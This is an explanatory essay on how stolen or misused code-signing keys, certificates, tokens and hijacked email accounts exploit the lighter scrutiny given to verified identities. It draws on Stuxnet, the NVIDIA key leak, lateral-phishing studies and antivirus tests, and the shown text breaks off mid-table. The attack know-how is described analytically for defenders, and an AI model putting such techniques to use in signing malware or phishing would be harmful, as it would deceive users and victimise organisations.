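# How stolen and misused credentials exploit the trust placed in verified identity

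## What a credential proves and what people take it to prove

An identity system lets one party confirm who signed a program, published a code package or sent a request. The party seeking recognition presents a credential, such as a private key, a certificate or a token, that proves its identity or authority. A verifier, which may be a person, a program or an online service, checks the credential and decides what to allow. Verifiers tend to look less closely at a party they have identified than at a stranger. An attacker who gets hold of somebody else's credential therefore gains borrowed trust, the lighter treatment that the credential's owner earned.

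Suppose a person downloads an installer for an accounting program. The operating system checks the file's digital signature, finds it genuine, matches it to a reputable software company, and installs the program without a warning. But the company never made the program. Someone copied its signing key and used it to sign malware they had written. The check worked correctly. MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, distinguishes this from the cruder trick of attaching an invalid signature, because malware signed with stolen material carries a valid one.

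### Keys, certificates and tokens

A digital signature starts with a key pair, two large numbers that the owner generates together. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so the owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a program, the publisher runs the file through a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short digest of fixed length, then applies the private key to the digest to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against a new digest of the file they received. If even one byte has changed, the digests won't match.

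*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) writes K for the public key and K⁻¹ for the private key, and states the two properties that signing depends on. First, decrypting with one key undoes encrypting with the other, so Decrypt(K, Encrypt(K⁻¹, x)) = x for any message x. Second, someone who picks a message x without knowing K⁻¹ cannot compute, in any practical amount of time, a y for which Decrypt(K, y) = x, so knowing the public key is not enough to forge a signature.

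A public key is a long number that does not identify its owner. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), the rulebook that certificate issuers and software platforms maintain together, defines a certificate as a document that uses a signature "to bind a public key and an identity". To get a code-signing certificate, a publisher sends a public key and evidence of its identity to a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that issues certificates on which others rely. The CA checks the evidence and signs a statement that the key belongs to that publisher, which then ships the certificate with each program. The user's computer can check the CA's signature because the maker of its operating system installed a list of CA keys in advance. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) pointed out that any CA can certify any publisher, and that there is no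 official list even of the organisations able to issue code-signing certificates.

Tokens do a similar job for live requests. Someone logs in once, a server issues a piece of data that records the login, and later requests carry that data in place of a password. Kerberos, a login protocol from the 1980s that Lampson and colleagues analysed, uses an early kind of token called a ticket. A Kerberos user presents the ticket and a second, very short-lived message made with a secret key tied to the ticket, so a copied ticket is of little use without the key. Many tokens on today's web are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, without proof that the server issued the token to that holder.

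Checking any of these credentials is authentication, and deciding what the authenticated party may do is authorization. Lampson and colleagues framed the two as the questions "Who said this?" and "Who is trusted to access this?" and handled them with separate mechanisms. A guard receives a request, determines its source, then checks a list attached to the requested file or device, which specifies who may perform which operations on it.

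Code signing often has no list of approved publishers. Among the policies that Kim and colleagues describe for signed programs, one allows software from a chosen set of publishers, which is a real authorization rule. Another allows every program whose publisher the computer can identify, so identifying the publisher is enough to authorize the program.

### From a valid signature to a safe program

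A verifier never deals with a person or a company directly. In the theory of Lampson and colleagues, everything reaches a computer over some channel: a terminal line, a network connection, a cryptographic key. To get from the channel to a name they define a relation called "speaks for", written A ⇒ B. If A speaks for B, then whenever A says something, a verifier may take it that B says the same thing. In symbols, with ⊃ for "implies" and s for any statement:

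(A ⇒ B) ⊃ ((A says s) ⊃ (B says s))

On this account, a public key speaks for whoever knows the matching private key. Certificates rely on what the paper calls the handoff rule, under which a party that already speaks for A can appoint another channel to speak for A. Let C be the CA's key, K the publisher's key and A the publisher, and let ⇒ mean "speaks for". The verifier starts by believing C ⇒ A. The CA signs a certificate, which amounts to C says (K ⇒ A), and the handoff rule then gives K ⇒ A. So when K says "this is my program", the verifier concludes that A says so.

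The starting belief is that the certificate authority (CA) speaks for every publisher it certifies. Lampson and colleagues concede that this looks far too strong, but they defend it because a CA could always certify one of its own keys as a publisher's. Anyone who relies on the CA's certificates has therefore already given it the power to impersonate that publisher.

People who apply the theory tend to overlook two of its features. It takes the security of the keys as an input, without precise assumptions about it, and one belief about the keys' security depends, in the paper's words, on "prudent behavior" by the key holders. It also gives "says" a deliberately weak meaning. When the rules yield "A says s", A may not be present and may never have seen s. The rules only allow the verifier to "proceed as though A has uttered s".

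People who see a valid signature usually go a good deal further than that. Their reasoning, spelled out, runs:

1. The signature checks, so this key signed the program.
2. This key signed it, so the key's owner signed it.
3. The owner signed it, so the owner meant to release it.
4. The owner meant to release it, so it is safe to run.

Cryptography establishes only the first line, and only if the algorithm is sound. Kim and colleagues recount that the makers of the Flame malware found a way to produce collisions in the hash function MD5, meaning different inputs with the same digest, which let them pass their file off as part of Windows Update. MD5 was one of the two digest functions that Lampson and colleagues had recommended as practical in 1992. Such breaks are rare and difficult, though, and attackers have easier methods.

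**"The key's owner signed it"** is a safe conclusion only if the certificate names the right party and nobody else can use the key. The CA/Browser Forum includes the second condition in its definition of a signature, which the signer creates by means it "can maintain under its sole control". Signers can lose that control, as when the Stuxnet worm carried drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. In *Ten Risks of PKI*, a critique of public-key infrastructure (the system of CAs, certificates and keys), Ellison and Schneier (2000) observed that most people keep their private key on an ordinary computer, where viruses can reach it. They also noted that some legislators had written the inference into law. Under the digital-signature statutes of Utah and Washington at the time, if an approved CA had certified a key, its owner was legally responsible for whatever was done with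 it, even if someone else had used it. By contrast, when a credit-card customer disputed a mail-order charge, the merchant had to prove that the customer had made the purchase.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the owner meant to release what was signed, even if the key is secure. Ellison and Schneier asked whether an infected computer could get a tamper-resistant signing device to sign something its owner never intended. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, says signers should verify that the people submitting code have the authority to do so, and may need two or more trusted people to approve each signature. These rules are sensible, but the signature is the same whether or not anyone followed them. MITRE lists a group, TeamPCP, that compromised projects' release workflows so that malicious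 packages received the projects' legitimate signatures.

An ordinary code signature carries only the publisher's name, and a more informative record would help. Lampson and colleagues wanted a system that could report a request as coming from "Abadi working through a remote machine" rather than just "Abadi", because some machines along the way are less trustworthy than others.

Ellison and Schneier argued hardest against the inference "It is safe to run". They explained that cryptographers who call a CA "trusted" mean only that it looks after its own private keys well. It does not follow that the CA's certificates are good enough for a given purpose, whether a tiny payment or a million-dollar purchase order. As they described it, the certificate industry's sales argument is that a certificate gives you the keyholder's name, so you know who the keyholder is, and that is what you needed to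 know. Each step is weak, because many people may share a name (their example was John Robinson), and knowing who someone is does not tell you what to let them do. A verifier who treats an identity certificate as a permission carries the risk alone.

Issuers now make much the same point in their own rules. Extended validation (EV) certificates involve stricter checks on the applicant than ordinary ones, but the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) state that they focus on the identity of the named party and "not on the behavior of the Subject". They give no assurance that the holder is honest, obeys the law or is "safe" to do business with. The Forum's code-signing rules also acknowledge that a certificate identifies only the publisher, not any particular piece of software. But the aims listed in those rules include helping to establish the legitimacy of signed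 code and limiting the spread of malware, so users who take a signature as a mark of safety have some basis for doing so.

Signatures are still useful. The security engineer Ben Laurie, in *Seven and a Half Non-risks of PKI*, agreed with Ellison and Schneier that vendors had oversold the technology, but he disputed many of their arguments and added that nothing else then available even began to solve some of the problems. Kalu and Davis (2025) make the case for signing in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*. Software registries such as npm and PyPI, from which programmers download packages, can secure their own servers but not the mirrors, company proxies and removable drives a package may pass through afterwards. A signature travels with the file, so the last recipient can repeat the check. They rate signing as more important as the number of parties grows, from two when a developer hands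 over a file directly to three with a registry and four with a mirror behind it.

That argument about what happens to a file after somebody signs it seems right. Kalu and Davis also say a signature shows that the claimed publisher produced the file, but that is true only while the publisher alone controls the key.

The browser padlock shows only that the connection to a website is secure, which can be true of a fraudulent site too, but many people read more into it. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark showed 1,880 American users of Google's Chrome browser mock-ups of an unfamiliar online shop, and at the end asked what the padlock meant, allowing several answers. About 74% chose "the website is secure", and 51% that it was safe to enter data. Only 11% chose the secure connection and nothing else. The researchers, who work at Google, count the remaining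 89% as holding misconceptions. That is a strict standard, since 59% of respondents expected a secure connection along with other things.

Among people who saw the padlock, those who mentioned it when explaining their judgement were also more willing to buy. Of these, 89% would have continued with the order, compared with 63% of those who did not mention it. Fewer than half mentioned it, and the paper warns that a survey about trust probably makes people think harder about the icon than they would while shopping.

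### Where the chain breaks

Kim and colleagues sort code-signing weaknesses by whether the fault lies with the user's computer, the publisher or the CA. Cooper and colleagues list threats including stolen keys, unauthorized certificates and the signing of malicious code. The table draws on both and adds the case of a legitimate holder who does what an outsider wants. In every row, the signature or token still passes verification.

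| What goes wrong | What the attacker gets | Inference that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the key | The power to sign anywhere in the owner's name | The key signed it, so the owner did |
| Someone uses the owner's signing machine in place | The owner's own system signs the attacker's code | The owner signed it, so the owner meant it |
| Someone deceives the issuer | A real company's name on the attacker's key | The key signed it, so the named owner did |
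| Someone steals the issuer's own key | Valid credentials in any name the attacker likes | The key signed it, so the named owner did |
| Someone manipulates the legitimate holder | A willing signature or action that serves the attacker | The owner signed it, so the owner meant it |

The repair depends on what went wrong. If a thief steals one publisher's key, the certificate authority (CA) can revoke the certificate, telling verifiers to stop accepting it. If the thief has the CA's own key, revoking one certificate achieves little, because the thief can make another. According to Lampson and colleagues, to replace its key the CA must sign a new certificate for every existing one, get its new public key to every client, and keep certificates under both keys in the database until the last client has switched. If an attacker has manipulated the holder, no secret has leaked, and a replacement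 credential would go to the same person who was tricked.

The table leaves out publishers who are dishonest from the start. According to MITRE, the criminal group FIN7 bought some of its code-signing certificates legally. In such cases, the inference that the software is safe fails even though the other three hold, and the attacker isn't using another publisher's reputation.

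## How verified identity reduces scrutiny

Verifiers inspect parties they have identified less closely because inspection takes time and a known name is a quick way to decide where it is needed. Windows is a well-documented example because Microsoft tells software publishers how to earn this lighter scrutiny.

### Publisher reputation on Windows

When someone runs a program downloaded from the web, Windows queries SmartScreen, a Microsoft service that tracks how files and publishers have behaved. Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's Defender security products, describes the possible outcomes in *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024), a post on the blog text/plain. Windows runs files with a good record without a prompt, blocks known malicious files, and shows a warning that the user has to get past before running an unknown file.

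SmartScreen judges a file by its hash, the certificate behind its signature, or both. The certificate matters most when a publisher releases an update, because every new version has a new hash. An unsigned update starts with no record, while a signed one can inherit its certificate's reputation. Lawrence therefore advises publishers to sign everything with one certificate and keep it as long as they can. This is sensible advice, but it lets a thief who copies that one key exploit the reputation of everything the publisher has signed with it. Lawrence also warns that if attackers sign malware with a certificate, Windows may stop trusting the owner's legitimate files.

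Microsoft gives no exact threshold for building reputation, but says it can take several weeks and hundreds of clean installs from a wide audience. Until then, even a validly signed program triggers the warning, although the dialog shows the verified publisher's name. *Issued for Abuse* (2018), a study of the underground trade in code-signing certificates, notes that malware authors can't suppress the warning with a valid signature unless the certificate also has a reputation. Kim and colleagues saw the same drawback in certificates that criminals obtain through unknown shell companies. An established publisher's key is therefore worth more to an attacker than a new certificate in an invented name.

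Extended validation (EV) certificates used to receive instant reputation from SmartScreen, as Kim and colleagues reported in 2017. According to text/plain, this lasted from about 2013 to about 2019. During that time, Windows accepted a more thorough identity check in place of a record of good behaviour. Microsoft has since dropped the rule, so every certificate now has to build its own record, and it tells developers that paying extra for EV solely to avoid the warnings "is no longer justified". The change makes newly bought certificates less useful to attackers, but a stolen certificate with years of clean releases remains as useful as before.

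Other parts of Windows still rely heavily on identity. Programs from the Microsoft Store are signed by Microsoft and never trigger SmartScreen's download warnings. Smart App Control, a Windows 11 feature that decides whether a program may run, first uses a Microsoft service to predict whether the program is safe. If the service can't make a prediction, Microsoft says, the program may still run as long as its certificate comes from a CA in the company's trusted root programme. Smart App Control blocks an unsigned program unless the file already has a good reputation.

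### Antivirus products and automatic updates

Antivirus vendors have a practical reason to check signed files less strictly, because flagging a harmless program annoys customers. According to Kim and colleagues, some products keep allowlists, lists of software to let through, based on code-signing certificates. Symantec told developers to sign their software to avoid false alarms. The researchers also believe that products use signatures to decide which files to scan first, to reduce the load on the user's computer.

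Automatic updates reduce scrutiny further. If the same certificate signed both the original program and a new version, an updater may install the new version without asking anyone. Many popular programs, including Chrome and Firefox, also arrive through a stub installer, a small program that downloads the current version of the full one. text/plain notes that a stub rarely changes, so its good reputation can last for years while the software it fetches changes with every release. SmartScreen checks only the file that the user launched. Lawrence therefore tells publishers to make the stub verify the signatures on whatever it downloads, so this protection depends entirely on the publisher's key.

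To find out how much antivirus products rely on signatures, Kim and colleagues took five unsigned samples of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. On VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with dozens of antivirus products, between 56 and 58 products detected each sample. The researchers then took two expired certificates that CAs had issued to different publishers, along with signatures made under them, and attached each pair to each sample, producing ten altered files. None of the signatures matched the file it was attached to, so any product that checked properly would have rejected all ten.

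Thirty-four products missed at least one altered copy of malware that they had detected when it was unsigned. The worst three, nProtect, Tencent and Palo Alto, each missed eight of the ten altered files. Microsoft and Symantec each missed two, and Kaspersky missed one. The choice of certificate made little difference. The detection rate fell by 20.7% on average. The misses total 118, about a fifth of the roughly 570 detections expected for the ten unaltered files. About twelve products therefore missed a typical altered file, and about 45 still caught it.

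The experiment shows that some products trusted files more merely because they carried a signature, even an invalid one. Windows did not, and showed the same warnings that it shows for unsigned software. Because the signatures were invalid, the experiment doesn't measure how leniently products treat properly signed malware, and a thief with a real key might do better or worse.

Some of the misses may have another explanation. Attaching anything to a file changes its hash, so a product that recognised the ransomware only by its hash would have missed it whatever the researchers attached. Kim and colleagues don't describe a control, such as the same samples with meaningless data added. Their explanation has some support, though. One of the antivirus companies they notified confirmed that its product failed to check signatures properly and said it would fix the problem. A second confirmed the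 issue without giving details.

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat, so it is unclear how many of the 34 products still behave this way. The closest later test, *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations in Online Malware Detection* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used Android apps. Android won't normally install an unsigned app, so a signature is useful to a scanner mainly for showing whose key made it. The researchers stripped the signatures from 22,502 malicious and harmless apps. They re-signed one set of copies with a publicly available key from the Android project and another with a newly made key, then sent everything to VirusTotal.

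Re-signing with the public key changed 25.4% of the malicious verdicts to clean, and re-signing with the new key changed 24.2%. On a later rescan, the figures were 12.8% and 23.3%. Re-signing changes a file's hash whichever key is used, so a gap between the two keys points to the certificate. The gap was large for Symantec's product, which lost 10.7% of its detections under the public key and 59.0% under the new one, and for Alibaba's, which lost 2.1% and 97.7%. ESET's lost at most 0.3% under either key. Meng and colleagues conclude that products with large gaps treat the certificate as an important clue, and perhaps the deciding one. Neither key belonged to a reputable publisher, so the test shows that some products' verdicts depend on the signer's identity, but it doesn't measure how much trust a file gains from a reputable signer.

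### Mail from a colleague

People also check messages less carefully when they recognize the sender's name. In lateral phishing, an attacker takes over an employee's email account and uses it to send fraudulent messages to other people, often with a link to a fake login page. Because the message comes from the employee's real account, it passes both the technical checks on the sender and a colleague's quick look at the name.

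Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, studied 113 million messages that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. All 92 were customers of Barracuda Networks, a security company that took part in the research. User reports and a purpose-built detector identified 1,902 lateral phishing emails from 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organisations. The team had chosen 23 of those organisations because they had already reported such attacks. The other 69 organisations in the study were a random sample, and 10 of them (14%) had at least one incident in the seven months.

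The researchers couldn't see directly who had been fooled, so they counted an attack as successful if a recipient's account soon began sending phishing emails of its own, with matching content or after a reply suggesting that the recipient had fallen for the first one. By this test, 17 of the 154 hijacked accounts (11%) led to the takeover of at least 23 more. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses victims at other organisations and accounts that the attacker took over but used for something else. It could also overcount, if the attacker had broken into both accounts separately.

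The median attacker gained one new account for every 542 colleagues contacted, and the most successful gained one for every 26. Most of these attackers made little use of the mailboxes they controlled. Only 7% of the incidents involved a message tailored to the recipient or the organisation, and 3 of the 180 addressed the recipient by name. Some made more effort, and in one case the attacker replied from the hijacked account to reassure recipients who had written back to ask whether a message was genuine.

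*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a large public university sent simulated phishing emails to 9,129 of its employees, mainly to compare messages written by GPT-4 with those written by a communications professional. Some emails appeared to come from the recipient's supervisor, some from an official university address and some from an employee the recipient didn't know. The supervisor version was among the most effective. When the researchers questioned 34 employees who had entered data on the fake page, the main reasons the employees gave included the sender's identity, the message's relevance and its urgency.

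Neither study shows how much difference the familiar name made. Ho and colleagues had no matching set of messages from outside accounts. In the university's exercise, each sender used a different pretext: the supervisor wrote about professional development, the official address about glasses for a solar eclipse, and the unknown colleague about a job offer. A clean test would send the same message from a known and an unknown account.

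### When a stolen credential pays

The attacker's side of this is simple enough to write down. Suppose a verifier inspects verified items with probability s and unverified ones with a higher probability u. An inspection catches an attack with probability d. An unverified attack then gets through with probability 1 − u·d, and a verified one with probability 1 − s·d. Let V be the value of a success to the attacker and c the cost of the credential. Without the credential the attacker expects (1 − u·d)·V, and with it (1 − s·d)·V − c. Stealing the credential pays when the second is larger, which reduces to

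(u − s)·d·V > c

The left-hand side is the value of borrowed trust. It falls to zero if the verifier inspects both groups equally, no matter how distinguished the credential's owner is. It rises with d, so stolen credentials become more valuable if a verifier uses a better detector mainly on strangers.

The formula assumes that the attacker knows roughly how often inspections happen, loses only the attempt if caught, and uses the credential for a single attack. A credential that lasts for n attacks before anyone revokes it is profitable when n·(u − s)·d·V > c, and Kim and colleagues found that issuers left most abused certificates unrevoked. The cost c includes everything needed to make the credential useful. On Windows, that means reputation as well as a signature, and a thief who steals an established key gets both.

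In a hypothetical example, a service handles 900,000 verified items, 90 of them malicious, and 100,000 unverified items, 1,000 of them malicious. It inspects 10% of the verified items and 90% of the unverified ones (s = 0.1, u = 0.9), and inspection catches 95% of the malicious items it covers (d = 0.95). A malicious item therefore gets through with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.905 if it is verified and 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145 if it is not. Thieves then use stolen credentials to send another 900 malicious items.

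| Group | Items | Malicious | Share malicious | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, before the thefts | 900,000 | 90 | 0.01% | about 81 |
| Verified, after the thefts | 900,900 | 990 | 0.11% | about 896 |
| Unverified, throughout | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 145 |

After the thefts, the share of successful attacks that carried a verified identity rose from 36% (81 of about 226) to 86% (896 of about 1,041). Verified identity is still informative, though, because a verified item is about nine times less likely to be malicious than an unverified one.

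Credentials may still be informative even if nearly every attacker in a list of recent break-ins had valid ones, because the list leaves out the strangers whom inspection stopped. A light check on verified items may also be inadequate, even if their average record is good. In the example, an attacker would gain from buying a credential at any price below 0.76·V, where V is the value of a successful attack.

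### Whether random checks would do better

If attackers can see who gets the light check, a verifier might do better to choose people for closer checks at random. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) made this case about CAPS, the computer system that selected US airline passengers for closer searches. In its example, an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. The airport could choose all 8% at random, or let CAPS choose 6% by a secret profile and choose the other 2% at random.

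Chakrabarti and Strauss saw a weakness in the fact that passengers know when staff have singled them out. A terrorist group can send its members on harmless trips, note who never gets a special search, and give one of those the real mission. Keeping the profile secret doesn't prevent this. Using admittedly arbitrary figures, they assumed that a thorough search catches an attacker 75% of the time and ordinary screening 25%. Under random selection, the chance of catching an attacker is 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92, or 29%. If the group has found someone whom CAPS never flags, that person faces only the 2% chance of a random search, and the chance of catching them is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98, or 26%.

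That limit assumes endless practice trips, so they also simulated groups that took fewer. They gave attackers higher average risk scores than other passengers, varied how good the profile was, and simulated 7,000 attacks for each setting. CAPS did worse than random selection once the group required four unflagged trips before an attack, almost regardless of the profile's quality.

By the arithmetic in Carnival Booth, CAPS does better than random selection only if its profile flags more than 6% of attackers, because it flags 6% of passengers overall. The invented example has the same kind of threshold. If the service there spread its inspections evenly after the thefts, it would inspect about 18% of all items, and about 1,650 attacks would get through instead of 1,041. Targeting strangers works better than inspecting evenly as long as a verified item is less likely to be malicious than an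 unverified one. That advantage would disappear if thieves raised the number of malicious verified items from 990 to about 9,100, or to a smaller number if the attackers who now arrive as strangers switched to stolen credentials. Carnival Booth describes attackers who have all switched. Credential thieves may find switching easier than terrorists would, because a stolen certificate's clean history already suggests how verifiers will treat it, so the thieves have less need to probe.

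Scrutiny is limited, so it has to be rationed. In the invented example, inspecting everything would take about a million inspections instead of 180,000. Chakrabarti and Strauss accept the need for rationing, since US airports were handling over 639 million passengers a year, and the random searches they propose are one form of it. The dispute is over what should determine who or what gets inspected.

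Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, criticised both supporters and opponents of passenger profiling. Supporters, they wrote, talk about spotting dangerous people but say little about whether the search that follows would find anything. Opponents assume that a group has an unlimited supply of members whose risk scores are independent of one another, and overlook that an attacker may learn from a practice trip that he gets flagged. In the paper's example, a lone attacker has a 60% chance of being flagged. Ordinary screening stops him 20% of the time, and the thorough search given to flagged passengers stops him 85% of the time. He attacks only if his chance of success is at least 25%. Without a practice trip, his chance is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 41%. If he practises first and is flagged, he gives up because his chance would be only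 15%, so his overall chance falls to 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%.

This kind of deterrence probably works less well on software and email. An attacker loses little from a failed attempt there, and 94% of the hijacked accounts that Ho and colleagues studied sent phishing to more than 100 people each. But another of Martonosi and Barnett's results doesn't depend on deterrence. They write the chance of stopping an attack as roughly p + C·e, where p is the chance that the basic check catches it, C is the chance that the profile flags the attacker, and e is what the thorough search adds. A one-point gain in p adds a full point to the total, while a one-point gain in C adds only e points and a one-point gain in e adds only C points, both less than one. With Chakrabarti and Strauss's numbers, raising the basic check's success rate from 25% to 40% raises the random system's chance of stopping an attack from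 29% to 42.8%, a far bigger difference than the one between random selection and CAPS.

So the best investment is often in the check that everyone goes through, verified or not. The email detector that Ho and colleagues built works this way. It looks at how many recipients a message has, whether they usually receive mail together, how obscure the linked website is, and whether the text contains phrases common in phishing, but not at how trustworthy the sending employee is. On the test data it caught 87.3% of the known incidents, with fewer than four false alarms per million emails. Because attacks are so rare, only 23.3% of its alerts were real, and a person still had to sort through them.

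When people do the inspecting, checking more verified items at random takes a lot of labor. In the invented example, raising s from 0.1 to 0.3 doubles the total number of inspections and stops only about 188 more attacks. That is one catch per 958 extra inspections, compared with one per 105 or so when the service inspects strangers. But the catch rate alone understates the benefit, because the change also cuts the value of a stolen credential to an attacker from 0.76·V to 0.57·V, and the catch rate doesn't count any thefts this discourages.

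## Malware signed with stolen publisher keys

A stolen credential is more useful to a thief the longer the theft goes unnoticed and the longer verifiers keep accepting the credential. Researchers can measure both periods for Windows code-signing keys because each signed file contains its signature and certificate, and often a trusted timestamp, which anyone can read years later.

### How Windows checks a signed program

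Windows software uses a signing standard called Authenticode. As Kim and colleagues describe it, a signature passes through four steps:

1. A CA issues the publisher's certificate, usually through a chain in which the CA's root certificate vouches for an intermediate certificate and the intermediate vouches for the publisher's.
2. The publisher signs a hash of the finished program.
3. The publisher sends the hash to a time-stamping authority, a service that adds the current date and time and signs the result with its own key.
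4. The publisher ships the program with the signature, certificates and timestamp attached. The user's computer checks the signature against the file, follows the chain to a root certificate it already trusts, and looks up whether the CA has revoked the publisher's certificate.

Code-signing certificates usually last one to three years, but a program may stay in use for a decade. A timestamp proves that the publisher signed the program while the certificate was valid, so Windows still accepts the signature after the certificate expires. The time-stamping authority receives only a hash, so it cannot inspect the program. Malware authors use these services too. VeriSign, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had timestamped 38 of the malware files that Kim and colleagues examined.

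If an ordinary program fails these checks, Windows describes its publisher as unknown, but the user can still run it. However, 64-bit versions of Windows refuse to load unsigned drivers, which run in the core of the operating system. A malicious driver therefore needs a signature far more than an ordinary trojan does.

### Stuxnet and NVIDIA

The Stuxnet worm relied on drivers signed with stolen publisher keys to conceal its files on infected Windows computers. According to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), its aim was to reprogram industrial control systems, such as those that run power plants, and hide the changes from the operators.

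The earliest known version of Stuxnet, from June 2009, had an unsigned driver. According to a timeline from UT Austin, by 25 January 2010 its makers had a driver with a valid signature from Realtek Semiconductor, a large Taiwanese hardware company. An antivirus company in Belarus reported Stuxnet on 17 June, and VeriSign, which had issued the certificate, revoked it on 16 July. The next day, another Stuxnet driver turned up with a valid signature from JMicron Technology, also a Taiwanese hardware company.

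Researchers have only guessed at how the thieves got the two keys. *Stuxnet and stolen certificates*, on the antivirus company Kaspersky's Securelist site, suggested that a certificate-stealing trojan had infected both key owners. F-Secure, another antivirus company, passed on an observation by Pierre-Marc Bureau of ESET that both owners had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu.

eWeek's *Malware Stealing Digital Certificates Raises Security Concerns* reported that Realtek's certificate had already expired in June. Expiry does not affect files that already carry a timestamp, but revocation does, and it affects genuine files as well. Securelist had argued that recalling Realtek's certificate wasn't feasible because so much of the company's software would stop working. According to a post on the Cryptography mailing list, users would see warnings when they installed many genuine Realtek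 drivers, and 64-bit Windows would not run those drivers at all.

VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate, and Kim and colleagues found that the revocation took effect from the day the malware was signed. That date limited the damage because files Realtek had signed earlier stayed valid, though its later ones did not.

Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* nevertheless said that Stuxnet's driver would still load without any warning after the revocations, which would only stop the attackers from signing anything new. This is hard to reconcile with a revocation dated to the malware's own signature. Securelist's statement may describe how infected computers behaved in July 2010, whereas the revocation date determines the result a complete check should give, and Windows doesn't always complete the check.

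In 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into the chip maker NVIDIA and published about 20 GB of the terabyte of data it claimed to have stolen. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that the leak included two code-signing certificates that outsiders could use, one valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018. The security specialist Bill Demirkapi pointed out that Windows still accepted the expired certificates for drivers. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that within hours the researcher Florian Roth was posting links to malware signed as if it were NVIDIA's own code.

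Windows runs some drivers signed with expired certificates. Under a Microsoft policy quoted in Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022), Windows runs a driver if its certificate was issued before 29 July 2015 and chains to a supported CA. Microsoft presumably wanted older hardware to keep working. An expired certificate should otherwise be useless to a thief, because an honest time-stamping authority would date the new signature after the certificate's expiry. Vumetric treats only the older of the two NVIDIA certificates as covered by the policy, while HotHardware and Tom's Hardware describe both as usable. The newer certificate dates from 2015, so the policy covers it only if it was issued before 29 July.

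Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* described a malicious driver signed with a leaked NVIDIA certificate, which was revoked only afterwards. Sophos noted that Microsoft acts once someone has reported the signed malware.

### The first count of stolen keys

In 2017, Kim and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how common the practice is, using reports from 10.9 million computers whose owners shared data with Symantec. About one in 67 of the files that Symantec's antivirus had flagged carried a signer's name. The researchers excluded adware and other merely unwanted programs, whose publishers often sign under their own names, and kept only files that at least 20 antivirus products classified as malicious.

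That left 325 malware files. Of these, 136 had malformed signatures, most of which didn't match the file, like those in the researchers' antivirus experiment. The other 189 had correct signatures, which require the private key. Those signatures came from 111 certificates.

Kim and colleagues inferred how attackers had obtained each key from the other files it had signed. An impostor who tricks a CA into issuing a certificate has little reason to sign harmless software with it, so a certificate found on both harmless and malicious files probably belongs to a real publisher. The researchers judged that thieves had compromised 72 of the 75 certificates that fitted this pattern, and they traced the other three to infected developer computers. They attributed 27 more to failures by CAs, which had issued 22 to impostors posing as real companies or people and five to shell companies. Nine remained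 unexplained.

The researchers emailed 23 of the publishers whose signing keys they thought had been stolen, and eight replied. All eight confirmed that they owned the certificates, but only three already knew about the abuse, because their CAs had told them. One said that every developer in the company had access to the computers that held the signing keys. Two insisted that the antivirus products had raised false alarms, but the researchers checked the files and rejected that explanation.

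These numbers are better evidence of how attackers got their keys than of how much signed malware existed. The team deliberately set a strict threshold of 20 products so that it could examine every file by hand, and a threshold of five would have given 1,136 malware files. The practice began well before Stuxnet, since one certificate in the data was used to sign malware in 2003.

The three infected-developer cases involved Induc, a virus discovered in 2009. On computers that had tools for Delphi, a programming language, Induc altered the files that the Delphi compiler used. Every program the developer then built contained the virus, and the developer signed and shipped it as usual, so no key had to be stolen. In Symantec's data, Induc reached 93,016 computers, only 180 of which belonged to Delphi developers.

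Kim and colleagues call this ratio an amplification factor. It shows how far malware can spread inside software that people install on purpose, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the signature. They found about 1,554 infected program files and only three certificates that had signed any of them, so many of the files may have spread without a valid signature.

### Three million signed files

In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, a paper for a 2026 security conference, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues combined samples from VirusShare, a public malware collection, with 3.8 million signed files from a security company. They kept the files that at least three antivirus products flagged, which left 3,216,113 malicious files and 43,286 abused certificates. About 1.33 million of the files were outright malware, and the rest were unwanted programs such as adware.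 The certificates that signed malware were issued by 46 certificate authorities to publishers in 114 countries.

Zhao and colleagues first used Microsoft's signature-checking tool to filter out signatures that didn't match their files and certificates that didn't chain to a trusted root. The remaining 23,252 certificates came from recognised CAs, so the attackers must have been able to use the certificates' private keys. To find out how, the researchers read the reasons CAs had given for revoking certificates. They took "key compromise" to mean theft, and "privilege withdrawn" to mean that the attacker had got the certificate directly from the CA. In the second case, they looked up the certificate holder's name in OpenCorporates, a database of registered companies. If the name was there, they concluded that the attacker had stolen a real identity, and if not, that the attacker had invented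 one.

| Type of abuse | How the researchers recognised it | Files | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid signature | Signature malformed or doesn't match the file | 1,287,115 | 20,672 |
| Untrusted certificate | No trusted root vouches for it | 15,035 | 8,259 |
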